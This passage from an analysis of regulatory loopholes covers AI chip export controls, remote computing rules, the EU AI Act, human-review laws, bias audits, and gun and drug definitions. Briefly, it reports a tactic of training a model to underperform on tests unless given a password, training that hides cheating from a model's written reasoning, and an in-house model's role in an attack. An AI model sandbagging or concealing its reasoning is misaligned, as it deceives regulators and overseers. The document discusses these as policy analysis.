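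NASA researchers built an early one of these clusters in 1994 from 16 ordinary processors because it was much cheaper than a supercomputer. Scientists did not invent clusters to escape export law, so the controls lost coverage mostly through drift, although a foreign weapons laboratory could use the same method to avoid them deliberately. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, concluded that controls on individual machines no longer kept high-performance computing from the countries that worried the US government. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS because ordinary machines kept exceeding the old limits.

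### Chips that Nvidia redesigned for China

The October 2022 rule on AI chips took linking into account. The Commerce Department required a licence to send China any chip that met both of these conditions:

trillions of operations per second × bit length ≥ 4,800

transfer rate to other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. A chip can usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying the number of operations by the bit length gives about the same score at both lengths. The transfer rate matters because chips working together on a large training run constantly exchange results.

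Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it narrowly met both conditions. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing performance but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second. A few months later it did the same with its newer H100, reducing the transfer rate from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 in the Chinese version, the H800. Nvidia could sell both Chinese versions without a licence because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions.

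Nvidia made the chip with slower links only to avoid the rule, since customers elsewhere had no use for it. Avoiding the rule required little change, because Nvidia kept the processor and reduced only the speed between chips, which hardly matters for small jobs.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the transfer rate. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.) According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the bureau presented its new rules as closing loopholes, and the chip rule took effect on 17 November 2023. It uses two measures:

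total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. The area includes only silicon with modern transistor designs, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by attaching cheap silicon with older transistors. A chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92.

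The H800 performs about 989.5 trillion 8-bit multiply-and-add steps a second, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4.

| Rule | Test | H800 | Licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Performance of 4,800 and transfer rate of 600 | 15,832 and 400 | No |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800 | 15,832 | Yes |
| October 2023, alternative test | TPP of 1,600 and density of 5.92 | 15,832 and 19.4 | Yes |

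The density test is meant to stop manufacturers from splitting a large chip into small ones. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. If it were split into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, and would still need a licence. If it were split into four, each would have a TPP of 1,248, which is below the floor of 1,600, and would not need one. A buyer would then have to link four times as many chips, which would bring back the delays of 1990s clusters.

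Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed just below the new thresholds. A milder category in the 2023 rule starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, and the H20 has a TPP of 2,368, about a seventh of an H100's. But the H20 reads its memory slightly faster than the standard H100, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a trained model generates an answer. The 2023 formulas measure only arithmetic and chip area. They were suited to concerns about training, but the H20 was a good chip for inference at a time when reasoning models were making inference more important.

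In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, then changed its mind about refusing one. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. No formula can prevent a regulator from loosening its own rules in this way.

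### Smuggled chips

A trader who ships H100s to Malaysia with false papers and then sends them on to China is breaking the rule, and a better formula would not stop him. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range is a sign of how poor the checking was.

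The remedy is better knowledge of where chips go. Since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the government considers likely places for diversion. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The licensing rule is aimed at smugglers, but it also creates paperwork for legitimate buyers in those countries.

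Outsiders often can't tell a smuggled chip from a lawfully rented one. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions that Nvidia's advanced B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Whether anyone broke the law depends on who exported the chips, who owned them and what the exporter knew.

### Renting what a company cannot buy

A Chinese developer can train a model by renting time on chips in another country, sending its code and data over the internet and downloading the finished weights. For years the Commerce Department advised that computing offered as a service fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

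*BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026), by the American law firm Sheppard, reports that demand for the chips then fell steeply in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but a company that could rent them lawfully had little reason to take that risk.

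The government twice came close to regulating this trade. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and model weights, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the department also warned then that supplying data centres to train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military uses. Exporters had to investigate such sales, but the warning did not forbid them. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access, had not passed by November 2026.

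The department then acted without the bill, posting an interim final rule on 16 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on publication three days later. "Interim" means only that the public can comment while the rule is in force. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains the new control. (It calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, as a presidential order requires.) An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia and Iran. "Significant"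 means more than 12 million TPP in total, which Sheppard works out as 758 H100s.

The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a separate licence. Data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get one. An exporter can't protect itself by not asking questions, because "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. The exporter must also obtain the checks that the data centre has done on its customers, and a refusal to provide them is a warning sign.

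Renting through an intermediary does not avoid the rule either. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers computing used to train or supply a model for a restricted company. A Singaporean firm that rents the chips and gives such a company the model would therefore trigger it. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

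### What the remote-access rule leaves open

Sheppard points out that the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. A Chinese company that needed a licence holder's help to use 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could still rent the same number in Virginia without breaking this rule. Closing that route would probably take a statute other than export law.

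A developer could also train a large model without reaching the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. At a centre just below the limit, with 757 chips, the same run would take about five months. The rule adds up everything that restricted companies use at one centre, so dividing the chips among several Chinese customers would not avoid the limit. It also adds up use across "linked" centres, which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. But a developer could rent 757 chips from each of ten unconnected centres. It could hardly train one large model across them without linking them, though it could run separate experiments or generate training data at each.

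The law firm Morrison Foerster already suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separating it may make compliance easier to prove, or it may keep each site below the threshold.

The test of a company's nationality is also imprecise. In *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, Akin Gump objected that the bureau had not explained how to determine where a company has its headquarters under an earlier set of amendments. A firm with a registered office in Singapore, investors in three countries and most of its engineers in Beijing would be hard to classify.

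### A ban that may have existed since 2023

The October 2023 rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Alongside the new control, the bureau now reads those words as covering a data centre outside China if a Chinese company is its main remote user, with more than half of its computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau expects companies that violated this requirement to disclose the violation themselves.

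The old control and the new one cover different data centres, as these invented cases show.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to Chinese companies | 2023 control, as the bureau now reads it: over half, with one main user | 2026 control: over 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,900 | No (49%) | Yes (77.6 million) |
| 600 | 600, all to one company | Yes (100%) | No (9.5 million) |
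| 1,400 | 650 | No (46%) | No (10.3 million) |

Sheppard calls the claim retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about past data centres "contestable". Both are in effect objecting to a lack of fair notice, the principle that an agency may not punish people under a reading of a rule they could not have known. The US Supreme Court applied this principle in 2012 when it set aside the broadcasting regulator's findings against two television networks. Here, the 2023 text did not mention rented computing, and the bureau had published advice that computing services fell outside the regulations. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which seems odd if it thought it already had the power the act would give it.

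The bureau has a reasonable answer for some cases. Its old advice covered the service of providing computing, whereas the 2023 control applies earlier, to the export of the chips. If an exporter knew that a building in Malaysia would serve a single Chinese tenant, the chips were "for" that tenant in the ordinary sense. The 50% line is much harder to defend, because nobody could have worked it out from the words "for an entity". A company whose Chinese customers used 55% of its computing in 2024 could not have known that 45% would have been safe.

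The fairest course would be to enforce the 50% test only from November 2026. The drafters of the 2023 rule could have avoided the argument by adding "including by remote access" after "for an entity". WilmerHale questions whether the 2018 export control statute lets the bureau regulate computing services at all, so a court could still strike down part of the rule.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

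Even when avoidance worked, it took up computing capacity and engineers' time. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes how its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to move data between chips. They would have needed some units for this on a normal H100, so the lost bandwidth accounts for less than the full 15%. They also spent months of skilled work on the problem. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's difficulty was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

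Chinese chips were a poor replacement at first. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, and had gone back to Nvidia's. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, which is also consistent with a modest slowdown. But they were already behind before October 2022, and nobody can observe how they would have done without the controls.

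V3 shows that the 2022 rule left Chinese developers with very good chips. It is often cited as proof that the controls failed, but it is weak evidence about the 2023 rule, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until that rule took effect, and chips stay useful for years. The later controls probably made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers but did not stop any determined company from getting it. Scarcity also gave DeepSeek a strong reason to find cheaper training methods, and it published many of them, so some of the pressure helped other developers improve their models too.

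### Models that never leave the company

Rules on AI models can also miss a route if they cover a model when customers get it but not when its developer uses it. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Andrš (2026) asked in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* whether the EU AI Act has this gap. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the attack.

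The Act uses two legal terms for entering the market. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system or model for the first time, for distribution or use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use in the EU, either to somebody else or "for own use", which plainly covers some in-house systems. But this second term applies only to AI systems, meaning a model together with the software that makes it usable. The duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, depend on placing the model on the market.

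The case for covering in-house models relies mostly on a recital. Under it, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The recital exempts models used in "purely internal processes", but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. Andrš concludes that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

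The opposing case relies on the operative articles, since a recital helps to interpret EU law but can't create a duty by itself. "Supply" normally needs a recipient, and a company does not supply itself with something it already has. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, as well as systems and models made and put into service solely for scientific research. And a developer that runs its model only in California may not be using it in the EU.

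The strength of the argument for coverage depends on how the model is used. If a company uses an unreleased model to answer questions from its French customers, the model is essential to a service for others, and the argument is strong. If engineers in Paris use an unreleased coding assistant, they have probably put a system into service for their own use, but it is doubtful that the duties for models follow. If an AI in San Francisco designs experiments for its own successor, the company can call this pre-release development and point out that nothing has entered the European market. The argument for coverage is weakest in this last case, although it is the use that most worries people who fear recursive self-improvement.

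California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models and to send summaries to the state. European legislators could add a phrase such as "including use by the provider itself" to the duties for general-purpose models, and state whether use in AI research counts. They would also need to say when the duties begin, because a model in training has no first customer. The duties could begin when staff first use the model for work other than testing it, and the company's access logs would show the date.

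### When the developer publishes the weights

Many proposed duties, such as checking customers or refusing dangerous requests, fall on a provider that stands between the model and its user. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model themselves, with no provider to perform those duties, and can fine-tune it to remove its refusals.

The US has already tried to control weights through export law, but left this route open. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the control applied to "closed-weight" models. A developer would have needed a licence to send the file privately to one company in Brazil, but could have posted it publicly online without one. Officials had reasons to allow this, since export regulations generally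 don't cover published information, and a ban on publishing would have raised free speech questions and hurt researchers who rely on open models.

Nobody had to test the gap, because the government never enforced the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights. So the United States now restricts a Chinese company's use of 758 rented H100s but has no specific export control on the weights of a model trained on a much larger cluster. The remote-access rule might cover a model trained abroad specifically for a Chinese company, but it is much harder to argue that a model published for the whole world is "for" any one company that downloads it.

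Few developers would publish a model's weights just to escape a duty to check customers. A company that sells access would give up most of its revenue from that model, usually far more than the checks cost. Companies that publish their weights anyway lose nothing, but they aren't doing it to avoid the duty. In practice, the strictest safeguards apply to closed models, and a user who wants to avoid them picks an open model that may be only slightly less capable.

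The EU's wording works better here. Supplying a model free of charge still counts as placing it on the market, and the Act's exemption for open-source models does not extend to those with systemic risk. A developer therefore has to assess such a model before publishing it. Nobody can recall published weights, so any duty that matters has to apply before release. A drafter can write "making a model available by any means, including publication of its weights", and require the developer to test the version a user could produce with cheap fine-tuning. Even these rules bind only developers the law can reach, and many of the best open models come from Chinese companies that can publish weights without having any European customers.

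## Qualifying words, feature lists and exemptions

A rule that covers every route to a system can still miss that system because of a detail in its wording. An adverb such as "solely", a list of features or an exemption for research may let a company avoid the rule by making an easy change that does nothing to reduce the harm.

### "Solely" and the employee who clicks "confirm"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly serious effects. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the word "solely" has long been a concern. If a bank's software rejects a loan application and an employee clicks "confirm", the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated because a person took part. The "sole object" clause of 1899 had the same weakness,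 since adding a few shrapnel balls to a gas shell could exempt it from the ban.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted her data, and argued that it only supplied the score while the lender made the decision. The lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

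The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) treats a credit score as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on the German court's description, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". They also wanted to preserve the borrower's right to information about the decision's logic. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) adds that the court read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

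So an automated step no longer falls outside the rule just because a human acts at the end of the process. But a commentary on Mondaq raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice. The judgment surely covers a lender that rejects 97% of low scorers, but may not cover one that rejects 60%. A lender could also average the scores of three agencies, so that it draws strongly on none of them. The average would then be the lender's own automated decision, unless the employee who confirms it makes the actual decision.

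Regulators and courts have been sceptical of token human review. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities warned companies that they could not escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 a court of appeal in Amsterdam considered Uber's practice of blocking drivers from its app after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

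### What California requires of a reviewer

From July 2027, California employers may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Governor Newsom signed the law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), also covers an employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output. That employer must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and must not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision.

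A nominal review could still satisfy this text. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded only 70 items an hour. The statute lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the data that produced the output, so he can open the scanner log, see the figure of 70 and confirm the dismissal. If the scanner was faulty, the log contains the same error. The employer could also deny relying primarily on the software by pointing to a critical report that a supervisor wrote after seeing the software's output.

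Legislators loosened the wording as the bill advanced. An early version, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, required employers to involve a human whenever they used the output "to assist" a decision. By June 2026 the duty applied only when the employer primarily relied on the output, but the reviewer had to conduct an "independent investigation" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026). The enacted version replaced the investigation with corroboration. It also protects "employees", whereas the June version covered independent contractors too, so many drivers for delivery and taxi apps may fall outside it. A press release from the senator who wrote the bill still described human verification whenever a system assists in a dismissal, which is broader than the statute (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*,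 2026).

The act sensibly shifts the burden of proof to the employer once a worker shows that the employer used a system to make the decision. The employer must then prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But this clause refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the duties in the final text cover discipline and termination. "Deactivation" looks like a leftover from earlier drafts. A court would probably apply the clause to terminations anyway, but an employer's lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover them.

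To require real review, a drafter should give the reviewer the power to reject the output and require him to examine evidence that the system did not produce. In the packer's case, the reviewer would have to ask her what happened and check the scanner. If that takes 45 minutes of a manager's time at $40 an hour, it costs $30. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation, so skipping the review saves money only if the chance of paying the penalty is below 6%. Punitive damages and legal fees would lower that threshold.

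An inspector can identify a sham reviewer more reliably by planting errors in the files than by counting approvals, because someone who upholds 99% of a very accurate system's recommendations may be doing the job well. Airports already test scanner operators this way, by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags. If a careful reviewer catches 80% of planted errors, the chance of missing five in a row is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%, so a reviewer who misses all five probably isn't reading the files.

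### Why silence proves little in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of some hiring and promotion software since July 2023. It covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, an employer meets that test if it relies on a score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets the score overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its decisions. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reports that the drafters narrowed the law's scope late in the process.

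An employer covered by the law must commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students looked for these audits and notices in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly chose 391 employers from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students searched each company's website and job listings for up to 30 minutes, as a job seeker might. After the researchers had checked the students' findings and emailed the employers, they had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

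We can't calculate a rate of noncompliance from these low numbers, because nobody outside the companies knows how many used software that the law covers. The study calls this "null compliance" and lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing, which would have very different legal implications.

| Possible reason for finding nothing | How it would count |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such software | Outside the rule |
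| It has never heard of the law | Breach, if its software is in scope |
| It has decided that its software is out of scope | A correct reading, avoidance or breach, depending on the facts |
| It is still waiting for an auditor | Breach, if it already uses the software |
| It has an audit but chose not to publish it | Breach, if its software is in scope |
| It sends the notice by email or post | Compliance with the duty to notify |
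| It published the documents where few people would look | Probably compliance |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the others had complied by no longer using such software for jobs in New York, but it still used it elsewhere, so applicants in other cities didn't benefit.

The published audits were also suspiciously good. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so if a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. The fine for one continuing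 violation cannot exceed $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a discrimination case can cost much more, so a company with a bad audit may prefer to break the law by not publishing it.

The study is limited because its employers mostly offer professional jobs and the students did not apply for any, so they could not see notices sent after an application. Later counts were higher but still small for a city of New York's size. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 public audit reports by early November 2024. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for the law had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while his own auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

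A short annual filing requirement would make an employer's silence easier to interpret. Every employer that uses software to rank or screen applicants would name the product and, if it claims to be out of scope, say why. An employer that filed nothing would be in breach, and one that misdescribed its process would have filed a false statement. The filing would take honest employers perhaps an hour a year.

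### Rifles with one feature fewer

A manufacturer can often remove a listed feature and keep the dangerous ability, even though lists of features look more precise than words like "substantially". In 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture and sale of new "assault weapons", naming some models and setting a test for others. A semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine qualified if it had at least two of these features: a folding or telescoping stock, a pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor or threaded barrel, and a grenade launcher.

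Manufacturers removed the bayonet mount and flash suppressor, kept the pistol grip and went on selling much the same rifle, which fired the same ammunition at the same speed. The statute also banned "copies or duplicates" of the named models, but federal authorities applied those words mainly to exact copies.

Christopher Koper, Daniel Woods and Jeffrey Roth evaluated the ban in 2004 for the Justice Department's research institute. In the cities they studied, assault weapons' share of gun crimes had fallen by between 17% and 72%, mainly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. There was no clear fall for assault rifles, partly because altered rifles had replaced the banned ones. Before the ban, assault weapons had accounted for only about 2% to 8% of gun crimes. The evaluators could not clearly credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence, and expected renewing it to have a small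 effect at best, perhaps too small to measure. Congress let it expire that September.

The altered rifles explain only part of this result. The 1994 law also banned magazines holding more than ten rounds. The evaluators thought magazine size mattered more than the other features, because a larger magazine lets someone fire more shots without reloading. But the law exempted the millions of these magazines that people already owned, so they remained easy to buy.

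California later used a stricter list, under which one feature was enough if the magazine was detachable. Its regulations defined a detachable magazine as one that a person could remove without a tool, and counted a bullet as a tool. Manufacturers then fitted a catch that the shooter released with the tip of a bullet. The magazine still came out almost as quickly, but it legally counted as fixed. Legislators closed this gap in 2016.

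New York State's 2025 law on AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a human relationship, uses a feature list. It covers a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. Because the law joins these features with "and", a company could take its chatbot outside the definition by stopping it from asking unprompted questions. The company would then escape duties such as having a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, though a lonely user might be just as attached to the chatbot. California's law of the same year instead covers systems that can meet a user's social needs. This definition is harder to design around but also harder to apply, since a general-purpose chatbot may meet those needs for some users.

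### "A single function of the trigger"

Federal law defines a machine gun by its mechanism, as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's shoulder. The shooter holds one finger still and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand. Each recoil moves the trigger away from the finger, and the forward push brings it back, so the rifle fires hundreds of rounds a minute.

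In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles with bump stocks to fire more than 1,000 rounds into a concert crowd in about eleven minutes, killing 60 people. The federal firearms agency had previously ruled that several bump stocks were lawful, but in 2018 it classified them as machine guns.

The Supreme Court set that rule aside in *Garland v. Cargill* in June 2024, by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that the trigger must reset and move again before every shot, so each shot requires a separate function of the trigger. He added that the rifle does not fire "automatically", since the shooter must keep pushing it forward. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the shooter pulls the trigger once and the shots continue, and that the majority's reading helps manufacturers circumvent the law. The majority described the trigger's operation more accurately, though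 the dissent gave a better explanation of why Congress restricted machine guns.

A rule that described the result would have avoided the dispute. California, for example, bans any device that works the trigger of a semi-automatic gun to make it fire faster, however the device does this. Drafters of AI rules also choose between describing a mechanism and a result. California's definition of recursive self-improvement includes the phrase "without human input", which describes a mechanism. A limit on how much work the system completes between a person's substantive decisions would match the concern more closely, though an inspector would need good logs to apply it.

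### Three places to leave the EU AI Act

Yew and colleagues group the ways a company can avoid the AI Act by how much of the Act it hopes to escape. The company can try to stay outside the Act's scope, use one of its exemptions, or accept that the Act applies but claim a category with lighter duties.

A company could try to stay outside the EU AI Act by running its AI outside the EU and putting a person between the output and the European customer. For example, software in Singapore might rank job applicants, and an employee there might turn the ranking into advice for a firm in Paris. The company would argue that the firm used the employee's judgement, not the AI's output. Seed producers set a precedent by switching to radiation and chemicals when EU rules targeted genetic modification. The AI workaround looks weaker because a recital extends the Act to output "intended to be used in the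 Union" expressly to prevent circumvention. Yew and colleagues also suggest that software which only gives advice might lack the autonomy in the Act's definition of AI. This is doubtful because the definition lists "recommendations" among the outputs it covers.

The research exemption is an obvious target for evasion. A company could label commercial development as science, then use the resulting data or models in its products. Whaling provides a precedent. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against a Japanese programme that relied on a scientific exception to the international limits on whaling. The court compared the programme's design with its stated aims, considering, for instance, whether the research required killing so many whales. Japan then designed a new programme under the same exception and killed about 330 whales a year. Regulators could examine an AI company's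 research claim as the court did, by asking for the research plan and checking whether the company also uses the model to serve customers.

The AI Act's research exemption applies only to systems whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development, so it doesn't cover systems that also have other purposes. The qualifier helps the regulator here because it narrows an exemption. In a prohibition, "solely" has the opposite effect, because it excludes every mixed case from the ban.

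The Act also relaxes some duties for open-source models but doesn't fully define "free and open-source", so a company could claim the lighter duties while keeping restrictive licence terms. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 partly addressed this by excluding licences that restrict use once a product exceeds a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have such a term, set at 700 million monthly users.

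A company could market software for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education, so that it falls into a category with lighter duties. The Act classifies systems for assessing students as high-risk and imposes heavier duties on them than on general-purpose models. But the tactic may only shift those duties to a school or supplier, which can itself become the provider if it puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The children would then depend on an organisation that knows much less about the model than the company does.

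Carmakers set a precedent for designing products around legal definitions. Chrysler designed its PT Cruiser to count as a light truck, which had to meet less demanding environmental rules than a passenger car. Ford imported its Transit Connect vans as passenger cars, paying a 2.5% tariff instead of the 25% tariff on trucks, then removed the rear seats. Yew and colleagues describe both cases but mistakenly attribute the second to Chrysler. Ford treated the scheme as lawful avoidance, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the vans had been trucks all along, and in 2024 Ford paid $365 million to settle the matter.

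One proposed tactic is to train a model to score badly on tests unless the user enters a password. Volkswagen broke the law with a similar method, using software that reduced emissions only when it detected a test. A developer that used this tactic to conceal a model's abilities from the EU's AI Office would probably break the law too.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that most of this taxonomy is hypothesis, and no court had interpreted the Act when they wrote in 2025. Clear cases of avoidance remain scarce, partly because many duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The closest example may be Meta's licences for its image-handling Llama models, which since 2024 have withheld rights from companies based in the EU but let Europeans use products that others build with those models. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, but its main dispute with European regulators at the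 time was over privacy law, so the licences are weak evidence of an attempt to avoid the AI Act.

A drafter can limit an exemption to the activity that needs it. Until June 2026, California's SB 947 exempted any employer "complying with regulatory or contractual requirements" in supplying the federal government. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this far too broad for its national security purpose, and the bill's author agreed to narrow it. The final version exempts a system only "to the extent that" a federal law or contract on aircraft development, defence, space or national security requires it or makes it reasonably necessary. For example, a missile manufacturer can't use its defence contract to exempt software for disciplining canteen staff.

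## Adding a catch-all clause and a power to update

Better adverbs and narrower exemptions only close gaps that a drafter has noticed. A catch-all clause can close others by extending the rule to things nobody listed, and a power to update can do so by letting somebody change the rule later without passing a new law. A catch-all clause makes the law less certain, because people have to guess how far the clause reaches. A power to update makes the law less stable and depends on an official who may act late, badly or not at all.

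### Three catch-all clauses for one rule

A ban on grading a model's written reasoning during training could begin with this sentence:

"A developer must not adjust a model's weights using a score given to the model's written reasoning."

A developer could get much the same result without giving any scores. It could collect thousands of the model's attempts at a task, delete those whose reasoning mentions cheating, and fine-tune the model to imitate the rest. To cover this method, a drafter could add one of three clauses.

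The first covers similar methods: "This includes any training method substantially similar to scoring the reasoning."

Another clause covers training practices with similar effects: "This includes any training practice that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to make the model's reasoning substantially less likely to reveal misconduct."

The last clause covers conduct meant to avoid the rule: "A developer must not make any arrangement if one of its main purposes is to obtain the result of a banned practice without carrying out that practice."

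| What the developer does | Similar method | Similar effect | Done to avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes suspicious attempts because its lawyers suggested a way round the ban | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Deletes them because it has always cleaned its data this way | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Penalises cheating in final answers, which also makes the reasoning look cleaner | Not covered | Covered if the developer should have expected this | Not covered |
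| Switches to a model that reasons in numbers people can't read, because it performs better | Not covered | Arguable, since no written reasoning is left | Not covered |

The effect clause covers the most cases, including the third, which is ordinary and useful training. The avoidance clause spares honest developers but does not cover the last case, drift.

The avoidance clause uses "one of its main purposes" because a firm could escape a "sole purpose" test by showing that it had any other purpose. Britain's general anti-abuse rule for tax, adopted in 2013, uses similar words but covers only arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The tax authority must also consult an independent panel before it applies the rule.

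### Drugs altered to escape a list

Drug law shows how such clauses work. In the early 1980s, underground chemists in California sold altered versions of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Each new version was legal until the government listed it. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Under the Act, an unlisted drug counts as an analogue if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on either of the two strictest lists. Most courts also require that the unlisted drug have a similar or stronger effect, or that the seller claim that it does or intend it to. If the seller intends an analogue for human consumption, the law treats it like a drug on the strictest list.

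Nobody has defined "substantially similar". In 1992 Judge Babcock, a federal judge in Colorado, dismissed charges against sellers of a drug called AET because the definition of an analogue gave them neither fair warning nor protection against arbitrary enforcement. The government later listed AET by name, and by 2002 prosecutors were arguing that another drug, AMT, was an analogue of AET.

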